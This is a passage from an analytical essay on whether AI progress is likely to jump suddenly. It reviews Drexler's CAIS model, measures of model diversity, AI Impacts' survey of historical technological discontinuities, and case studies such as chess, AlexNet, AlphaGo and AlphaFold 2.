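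Developments since 2019 partly support each side. In 2023, Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that Drexler had neglected foundation models, large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Barnett read Drexler as describing a separate model trained from scratch for each task. With foundation models, a thousand specialised services may all depend on the same general system, so growth in the number of services is weak evidence that power over AI is becoming more widely spread.

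Many systems would not necessarily be safer than one. A commenter on *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* called a takeoff multipolar if the systems compete in the short term and collective if they do not. The commenter worried that competition could speed up AI progress and eventually use up resources that people need.

### A Cambrian explosion?

Life on Earth diversified rapidly about half a billion years ago, which biologists call the Cambrian explosion. One theory is that it happened because animals evolved vision, which made them much better at hunting and finding mates. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015), Gill Pratt argued that advances in technology were leading to a similar explosion in the "diversification and applicability" of robots. Pratt had run the Robotics Challenge, a contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA.

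*Robotics someone who ran DARPA's Robotics Challenge looks ahead* (2015) lists the eight trends behind Pratt's prediction, including better batteries, better design tools, more efficient electronics, and exponential growth in computing, data storage and wireless communication. All eight are things that go into making or running robots. Better batteries and faster chips could lead to hundreds of new kinds of robot or to a better version of the same warehouse robot, so someone would have to count the kinds to find out whether an explosion had happened.

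### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is a count, but a count gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with millions of users. A better measure is the effective number of types, exp(H), where H = −Σ p ln p and each p is one type's share of the total. H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If all the types are equally common, exp(H) is simply the number of types. It falls towards 1 as a single type takes over:

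| Shares of four model families | Count | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4.0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 2.2 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4 | 1.2 |

An analyst still has to decide what counts as a type and which quantity to use for the shares. Four chatbots with equal sales score 4, and so do a chatbot, a robot controller, an image generator and a program that predicts protein shapes if their sales are equal. If the analyst divides each of the four into five versions with equal shares, the score rises from 4 to 20 although the systems are the same. Shares of downloads may also produce a very different score from shares of revenue. One remedy is to compare the models' characteristics directly, or to trace which models developers built from which others.

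### Punctuated equilibrium

Punctuated equilibrium is a theory in evolutionary biology according to which species change little for long periods and then change rapidly in short bursts. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI. They divide the history of AI since 1943 into five eras, and the latest era into four epochs. These are the events they place at the boundaries:

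| Date | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth Conference | Academic meeting |
| 1986 | Collapse of expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules | Failure of an older technology |
| 2012 | AlexNet, an image-recognition program | Research result |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind most current language models | New design |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Larger model |
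| 2022 | ChatGPT | Product launch |
| 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Reasoning model |

These events have little in common except that they were important. Baciak and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT was not primarily a technical advance. They also name a second event for 1986, the revival of backpropagation, a method of training neural networks. They admit that they drew the boundaries in retrospect, using judgement. Without a rule for choosing the events, almost any history of a technology could be divided into quiet periods and turning points.

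They do propose a formal test. The test calculates H from the share of use that goes to each combination of AI system and setting, such as a country or type of institution. A "phase transition" occurs when H rises faster than some critical rate. They never set the critical rate or calculate H, yet they state that ChatGPT passed the test, that R1, a cheap reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, also passed, and that the AI agents of early 2026 did not.

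The test would also give odd results if someone did carry it out. H rises when use spreads out and falls when one system takes over. If four equal families gave way to one with 97% of the market, H would drop from 1.39 to 0.17, so the test would miss a sudden takeover. If one family with 97% of the market lost nearly all of it to another, H would rise until the two were level and then fall back to where it started, so a yearly survey might show no change.

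Baciak and colleagues' best numerical support comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 or 16 a year afterwards. But 8 points a year is hardly stasis, and a lasting rise in the rate is an acceleration rather than a short burst. The change also came five months before their boundary, the release of o1 in September 2024. They interpret the early date as a warning sign of the coming transition. Presumably they would also have counted a change in September as support, so it is hard to see what date would have counted against them. Their claim could be proved wrong if they fixed the critical rate, the data and the definition of stasis before looking at the results.

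They also argue that groups of small, specialised models will often suit institutions better than one large model. In one example, three models with a total of 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) score 0.82 for overall suitability, against 0.46 for a general model with 400 billion. These scores come from a formula rather than tests of real systems, and the formula penalises size by assuming that trust in a model falls exponentially as the model gets larger.

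### Families of models on Hugging Face

Better evidence about variety comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports more than 300,000 models there in August 2023. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 555,755 on 18 March 2024. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The total therefore doubled roughly every eight to ten months. Three figures are too few to rule out a sudden jump between them, but they look more like fast, steady growth.

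Some of that growth reflects the website's popularity, but there is also some evidence of new kinds of model. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) reports that the site held only language models until the end of 2020, when audio models and models that combine several kinds of data began to appear. The share of language models later shrank. However, developers had left almost 30% of models without a label to show what they were for.

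Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees of models. A developer can download a model, train it a little more on new data and upload the result as its "child", which others can adapt in turn. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lines on the site run to nearly 40 generations. Many descendants differ little from their parents. Of the IBM model's 18 children, 13 were quantizations, which are compressed copies that need less memory.

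Laufer and colleagues measured how much the models differed by comparing their descriptive labels, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of the same family were more alike than random pairs, but two children of the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent. If children changed at random, they should resemble their parent more than each other, so they must have been changing in similar directions.

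The number of models can rise quickly while many of the new ones become more alike. About 15% of derived models had a different licence, which sets out what people may do with a model, from the model they were built from. A single ordering of licences, running broadly from restrictive to permissive, accounted for 84% of these changes. Large original models often listed many languages, while their descendants tended to list one or a few, usually including English. The stated task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes also fitted a single ordering.

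This evidence concerns labels, and two models with the same labels may have quite different abilities. Software writes some of the descriptions, which probably makes derived models look more alike than they are. The family trees also omit relationships that developers didn't record, and two sizes of the same company's model can count as separate families. Because the labels come from one moment in 2025, they can't show whether variety rose suddenly. The studies also provide no common measure of diversification. Laufer and colleagues report counts, family trees and similarities but not an effective number of types, while Baciak and colleagues propose an entropy measure but don't calculate it.

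The downloads fit Drexler's picture quite well. The most downloaded model on the site was a specialised detector of explicit images, and the model with the most others derived directly from it generates images. Neither is the most generally capable system. But the site does not host closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, so its data cannot show who leads at the frontier.

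### How far ahead is the leader?

One measure of dominance is how long rivals take to match the leader. Baciak and colleagues report that by late 2025, the leading models from several laboratories were within about 10 ECI points of each other. At 15 points a year, that is about eight months of progress. The number of competitors had also grown quickly. Nine of the 15 major laboratories they list released their first model in 2023, counting Google DeepMind as new because a merger created it that year.

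Dominance is harder to maintain once open-weight models catch up, because anyone can download their parameters and almost any company can then have what the leader had. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, matched o1 on several benchmarks about four months after o1 came out. The usual lag is probably longer, since R1 attracted attention partly because it was so surprising.

These gaps are far too small for any laboratory to have outstripped the rest of the world by 2025. But if the leader began gaining 150 points a year instead of 15, a rival that stayed eight months behind would trail by 100 points instead of 10.

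## Sudden jumps in the history of technology

How surprising a jump in AI would be depends partly on how often other technologies have jumped. If most of them rose far above their trend at some point, AI may well do the same, but if hardly any did, people who predict a jump need a good reason to think AI is different. Starting in 2015, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such jumps.

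The investigators collected around ninety suggestions. Many were replies to questions on Facebook and Quora or entries for a reward on the group's website, and the investigators found others by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Then they had to decide what to measure. AI Impacts lists several possible measures for the cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, including the amount a worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, and the number of injured workers. The choice depended heavily on which data they could find. They settled on 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and deaths from syphilis. They left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

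AI Impacts studied technologies whose progress had looked abrupt to the people who suggested them, and its investigators favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump. It therefore offers its results only as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

### The formula

As a formula, the size of a discontinuity in years is:

size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

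In AI Impacts' example, a metric had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. It is now 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) describes a sudden jump in the length of suspension bridges. The record span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over 130 years at the earlier rate.

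If the past trend is exponential, the same calculation uses logarithms:

g = ln(last value ÷ first value) ÷ years between them

size = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ g − years elapsed

If the metric in the first example had been growing by 2% a year, the rise from 600 to 800 would have taken about 14.5 years, and the discontinuity would have been 9.5 years instead of 95.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years ahead of the previous trend and large if it is at least 100 years ahead. It doesn't count smaller ones. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged, without a statistical test, that the new point clearly broke with a well-established trend. Some filter like this is necessary because data can be sparse. The estimates of European book production, for example, are 50 or 100 years apart, so it isn't very surprising if one of them is a century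 ahead of the best-guess curve.

### The results

| | Ten years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of even ten years. Ten events produced the 14 large and robust ones:

| Year | Event | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
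|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
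| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new superconducting material | Record temperature for superconduction | 140 |

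There are more discontinuities than events because the pyramid counts in three metrics of height, the *Great Eastern* in two metrics of ship size, and the 1919 flight in two metrics of speed.

Large, robust jumps were rare even in this sample. In the average trend, they made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress. In trends that had at least one, they accounted for only 38% of progress.

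### Nuclear weapons, the telegraph and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as effective.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures this jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Gunpowder had about half the power of TNT in the year 800, and by 1942 the best chemical explosive had 1.85 times the power of TNT, so progress had averaged a little over 0.1% a year. At that rate, the 2,400-fold increase from 1.85 to the atomic bomb's 4,500 would have taken about 6,800 years, which the paper rounds to seven thousand. It finds a discontinuity of more than three thousand years on all the other trends it tried. On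 a straight line from gunpowder to 1942, the bomb came almost four million years early. The exact number of years means little when the gap is that large, but no plausible curve would have predicted the bomb.

Cost per unit of explosive power is a different story. These are AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars, for the energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
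| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bomb, 1946, with a share of the Manhattan Project's costs | $111,000 |

The comparison is rough because the nuclear figures cover whole bombs and the others cover only the explosive inside, but it is unclear whether the first nuclear weapons were any cheaper for their power than conventional ones. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reaches a similar conclusion for the war years. It also estimates that nuclear bombing cost about as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths, even including the Manhattan Project, and was ten times cheaper by 1950, when there were more than 100 bombs. Cost therefore improved over several years instead of jumping at once as power by weight did.

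AI Impacts thinks the jump in explosive power happened mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, though people often attribute it to the chain reaction, which requires a critical mass of material. Grace adds that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually have in mind a single pile of nuclear material that goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds to it. That sudden change within one device could happen whether or not explosives as a whole had improved smoothly.

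The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message, and the metric here is the average speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic. Ships held the record until 1858, raising it from about 11 knots in 1841 to just over 14 in 1856, or 0.21 knots a year. The first cable carried a message at the equivalent of 455 knots. At the earlier rate, that gain of 441 knots would have taken nearly 2,090 years. Subtracting the two years that had passed since the 1856 record gives a jump of about 2,085 years.

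But that cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also stopped working after about a month. Its 1866 replacement was fast enough to be another 1,335 years ahead of the trend, even though the trend by then included the first cable.

Penicillin shows that an important invention needn't produce a discontinuity. The investigators studied syphilis because it was one of the drug's main uses. US deaths from the disease fell sharply around the time penicillin arrived, but progress was never more than ten years ahead of trend between 1916 and 2015. Grace points out that the fastest fall began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. The previous drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was far more unpleasant. Not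 long before that, doctors were still treating syphilis with mercury and sometimes deliberately infecting patients with malaria. Treatment was therefore already improving very quickly when penicillin arrived. The investigators looked only briefly at how well the treatments worked and what they cost, so they may have missed a jump in either.

### Why some metrics jump more than others

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measure. A "product feature" is one desirable quality of something people use, such as the size of a ship. A "product performance proxy" is closer to the whole purpose of the product, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day. A "technical feature" is a basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a lamp.

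| Type of metric | Trends | With any discontinuity | With a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The two discontinuities in performance proxies were fairly small. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, and the Fairey Delta 2, a British aircraft, was 19 years ahead when it broke the airspeed record in 1956.

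One likely reason for the pattern is that people work hardest on what they care about most. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that when many people look for improvements, they find many small ones, which add up to smooth progress. Buyers of explosives care somewhat about power per pound but more about power per dollar, which didn't clearly jump in 1945.

A single feature can also jump because somebody decides to pursue it at the expense of everything else. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship, the *Great Eastern*, was about five times as heavy as any before it. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before they sold it. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but the shell was small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Its main purpose was to frighten Parisians.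 Both jumps reflect their builders' priorities more than a sudden improvement in engineering.

The split is less certain than it appears in the table, because many of the trends overlap. Ship sizes, structure heights and Atlantic crossing speeds account for 62 of the 73 discontinuities in product features, and the Pyramid of Djoser is listed three times. Six performance proxies are also too few to show that large jumps in such metrics are rare.

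Some of the largest jumps happened when a steadily improving technology first qualified for a record. Aeroplanes were getting faster every year before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so none could hold the speed record for the crossing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the speed that the fastest liners reached in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. When an aeroplane first made the crossing, it was around four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected 16 years of progress in aeroplanes all at once.

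The ballistic missile of 1957 is a similar case. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The previous record for a crossing was 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that reached the other side would break it by an enormous margin. Grace suggests that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. A jump in one metric can therefore be fairly predictable from another.

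### How much depends on the curve

The *Great Eastern* is the clearest example of how the choice of curve affects the result. There is no good record of the largest ships of all kinds, so the investigators compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships. The largest warship grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, by a measure based on cargo space. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons three years later.

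| Curve | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Nearly 1,800 |
| Exponential | About 400 |
| Hyperbola | 11 to 13 |

A hyperbola here is a curve of the form y = C ÷ (T − t), where t is the date and C is a constant. It rises ever faster and becomes infinite at date T. For the warships, T is around 1870. The curve reaches every possible ship size by that date, so a ship from 1858 can't be much more than a decade ahead of the trend, however large it is.

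The hyperbola fits the warships well, and using it also removes all the smaller discontinuities in their size. But it is a very poor guide to what happened next, since by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A reader who still prefers the hyperbola would remove one of the ten events from the list.

The headline figure of 12 trends in 38 is quite sensitive to choices like this. The *Great Eastern* provides the only large, robust discontinuity in two of the twelve trends, and the Pyramid of Djoser provides the only one in three others. The trend before the pyramid consists of a few estimated heights that rose from 5 to 13 metres over several thousand years, so calling it well established seems generous. Without the ship and the pyramid, the figure falls from 32% to 18%.

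Measuring jumps in years also makes them look large where progress has been slow. In 1569 Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, at 153 metres, two metres taller than the previous holder of that title. Heights had increased so slowly over the previous ten thousand years that those two metres count as more than a century of progress, though the researchers did not judge this case robust. In a metric that doubles every year, a jump has to be about a thousandfold to be ten years ahead of trend. A fast-moving field can therefore have some very large jumps without having a ten-year discontinuity.

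Gaps in the data can also produce false discontinuities. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 a year, speeds up to 6 a year, and isn't recorded again for six years. It has then gained 36, which is 18 years of progress at the old rate, so the formula gives a discontinuity of 12 years even though the metric never jumped. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the investigators suspect this is because they don't know about the machines in between.

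In 15 of Grace's 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Book output, for instance, went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 years shortly after the invention of the printing press. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow. But some of these discontinuities are probably only the first data point after an acceleration, which makes the link harder to interpret. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking.

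Finally, the method leaves out metrics that start from zero, like the number of Xootr scooters. AI Impacts argues that if a new invention matters, it should also show up in some broader metric that people were already improving. That is often true, but the investigators still have to think of the broader metric and find data for it.

### How common are jumps in general?

Estimating how often technologies jump requires a sample that wasn't selected for jumps. In 2020, for *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a list of histories on Wikipedia, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous.

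Sempere thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list. They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, cars, transistors, and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities. That would be 4 of the 50, or 8%, which he rounded up to 10%.

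Sempere's sample in *Added techprior database* (2020) is better than AI Impacts' for this purpose, but his measurements are much weaker because he used no formula and often had no data. He classed aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them, which may be true but doesn't measure progress. He probably included the transistor because of the MOSFET, a type that later made modern chips possible. The first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and the growth in computing power per dollar hardly changed when they appeared in 1959. Sempere admitted that his interest in discontinuities might make him see too many of them.

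He also counted some things that AI Impacts excludes. He called the polymerase chain reaction a discontinuity in itself because it was a revolutionary new technology. AI Impacts could count it only if there were an earlier trend for it to beat, perhaps in the cost of copying DNA.

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the 10% figure seemed reasonable but might be too high. AI Impacts had also investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which were on his list of big discontinuities. It had found a large, robust discontinuity in three of those seven, or about 43%, which taken alone would suggest that Sempere's guess of a third was too low. But his entries ranged from narrow products, such as condoms, to broad fields, such as robotics. A broad field contains many technologies and has many chances to produce at least one jump, so the rate for a single technology should be considerably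 lower.

Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries. Big discontinuities appeared in 24% of the entries in each group, while medium ones appeared in 29% of the broad entries and 10% of the narrow ones. With only 50 entries, the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

He also estimated how long a technology takes to have its first big discontinuity. The average was 88 years, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, and leaving out printing. That implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that has a jump at some point. Multiplying by the 10% of technologies that have a large and robust discontinuity gives about 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random. The figure is very rough, partly because the average leaves out technologies whose first jump is still in the future. For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30%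 chance of a large and robust discontinuity at some point, and 2% a year if it has one. He based this on his forecasting experience and said he had no principled method.

The 30% estimate is for a jump at any time in the history of AI. The chance of one at a particular moment, such as the arrival of AGI, would be much lower unless there is some reason to expect a jump then.

One commenter replying to Sempere distinguished a jump in technology from a jump in spending, and argued that a sudden rise in spending was unlikely to cause a large discontinuity in AI. If the US government had been running a secret AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years, it would have cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects at the time, which cost about $100 million. Yet computing for AI was growing so quickly that the project would have been slightly less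 than four years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it even as a moderate discontinuity. This is a good argument about AI Impacts' measure, but it is not very reassuring, since a government with 10,000 times as much to spend as anyone else could still do a great deal with a four-year lead.

Another commenter thought continuity was almost useless for judging risk, because with enough research a historian can usually find some number that rose smoothly before a great change, even if only a few specialists knew about it at the time. The commenter suggested asking whether the change was sudden for the other people it affected. For example, European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs.

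Sempere answered that he had not looked for smooth curves. He called radar a discontinuity because it improved so fast during the Second World War, even though it went through several versions, each better than the last. German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had deployed it.

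## Jumps in AI performance on single tasks

The AI results that people most often call jumps date from 2007 to 2020 and concern chess, image recognition, Go and the shapes of proteins. AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in AI, but that finding covers only chess and image recognition. In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose models made much faster gains on two newer tests, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, but neither test is old enough to have a settled trend.

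### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. It uses Elo ratings, under which a player with a 100-point lead should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player with a 400-point lead about 91%.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The only clear jump came around 2007. The paper dates it to 2008 and estimates it at four years of progress, rather than a bit over five.

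New hardware caused part of that step. The association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, overtook the previous leader. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists, whose hardware did not change, also showed a large jump, but it was about 120 points smaller. So the new computers apparently contributed about 120 points and Rybka the rest.

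Chess has the best baseline of any case here, with more than twenty years of regular progress before the jump. But the list leaves out special-purpose machines such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### AlexNet

In the ImageNet competition, programs label photographs. A program gets five guesses at each picture and is wrong if none fits. The best program was wrong on 28.2% of pictures in 2010 and about 26% in 2011. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet was wrong on only 16.4%, while every other team was wrong on 25% or more.

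AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the step in three ways:

| Measure of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| Error rate | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 6 |

The logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate are probably better measures than the error rate itself, because going from 50% errors to 49% should be much easier than going from 2% to 1%. On all three measures, AlexNet was well under ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend is based on a single year of progress, from 2010 to 2011, when the error rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points. At that pace, even a program that made no mistakes would have been slightly less than ten years ahead, so AlexNet could not have produced a ten-year discontinuity on the plain error rate.

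*Performance Trends in AI* (2017) originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing. A later correction withdrew this claim because gains in accuracy must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The correction describes roughly linear progress in the logarithm of the error rate from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012.

Progress on ImageNet may also have accelerated. AlexNet cut the best error rate by about 36% in 2012, after a cut of 8% the year before. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best error rate was down to about 4.5% by 2015, which is a further cut of about 35% a year. The 2012 improvement was therefore about as large as the ones that followed and looks unusual only next to the 2011 one, but one slow year is weak evidence that the earlier trend was slow.

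### AlphaGo and the resources behind it

In late 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won all five formal games against the European Go champion, Fan Hui, but lost two of five faster, informal games. The president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". The designer of Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, had expected such a result to take another decade.

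Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued in March 2016 that the step shrinks once one counts what DeepMind spent on it. These are the processors he listed, where GPUs are the chips best suited to running neural networks:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly fewer than 48 | 0 |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3 | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

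The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen, another Go program. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two working on its own Go program.

Other programs were improving quickly too. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, notes that programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go late in 2014, with very good results. Facebook's program rose two or three amateur grades in a few months. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only about a year too early. The trend slowed after that, so a forecast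 made in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the unadjusted trend, and might not be ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort.

He suggested keeping separate records for projects with small and large budgets. This would change the assessment of AlphaGo considerably. Its smallest version would be a modest improvement in the small-budget record, while its largest version would be almost the first entry in the large-budget record, with no earlier trend for comparison.

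Correcting for resources is useful for judging whether DeepMind's ideas were far ahead of everyone else's, but less useful for predicting what people will have to deal with, since a company can raise its spending quickly. Spending was rising fast in those years anyway. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two programs, or about tenfold a year, mainly because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

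Brundage also considered what would have happened if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later. With the same algorithms and much cheaper hardware, it might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in a single jump. If nobody works on a problem while chips get cheaper, the first serious attempt can benefit from many years of hardware progress at once.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, using one method for all three games but training separately for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong.

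AlphaZero does not look like a large jump in chess. Its rating was just under 3500 in 2017, and the best program on the Swedish list had 3529 in 2019, although ratings from different sources are only roughly comparable. The claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity is mostly about one system playing several games. AI Impacts hasn't investigated this claim, but asks whether anyone had been trying to improve that metric before.

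Before AlphaZero, researchers had done at least some work on methods that could learn more than one game. In 2013, DeepMind applied a single learning method to a range of Atari video games, and Brundage reports that by 2016 AI systems were well above human level on the median game. But nobody had tracked combined scores for chess, shogi and Go over time, so we can't tell how many years ahead of the trend AlphaZero was. Brundage also distinguishes a general method for building narrow systems from a general system. AlphaZero was a general method, but each trained version could play only one game.

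The number of positions a program examines is another possible metric. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero did far more calculation per position, because it ran a large neural network on each one it evaluated, so its lower count does not by itself show a gain in efficiency.

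### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is harder to dismiss. Since 1994, teams have competed every two years in CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. The organisers use proteins whose shapes are not yet public, so teams can't look up the answers.

The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their correct positions. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), a score of about 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and anything above 95 is as good as a laboratory measurement.

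Progress had almost stopped between the contests of 2002 and 2016. The best scores on hard proteins then rose quickly:

| Contest | Best scores on hard proteins |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Around 40 |
| 2018 | Over 60 |
| 2020 | Usually over 80 |

The rise to over 80 in 2020 was decades ahead of the trend from 2002 to 2016, perhaps centuries, because scores had barely improved in that period. But someone who extrapolated from the previous two contests would have predicted it fairly well, because the score had already risen by about 20 points between 2016 and 2018, and the 2020 rise was about the same size. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, was also less of an outlier, making the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

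From around 2010, a new statistical method made it much easier to work out which parts of a protein touch each other, known as its contact map, and in 2017 deep learning improved these maps further. Anyone tracking the accuracy of contact maps could have seen progress while the contest scores were still flat.

That doesn't fully explain AlphaFold 2's lead in 2020. Its median score across all the proteins was 92.4. On the hardest ones, the second-best predictions scored less than 60, about what the best had scored two years earlier. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* notes that other groups had also made major improvements, so AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of a field that was also improving quickly.

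The score then reached its ceiling. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, probably because the remaining differences are mostly errors in the laboratory measurements. The flat scores since 2022 are therefore weak evidence of whether the methods are still improving.

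### How long AI takes to cross the human range

People who expect AI to pass quickly from beginner to superhuman ability often argue that the range of human ability is small. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* answers with chess, where programs spent about four decades beating better and better players. AI Impacts also collected dates for other tasks:

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
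|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
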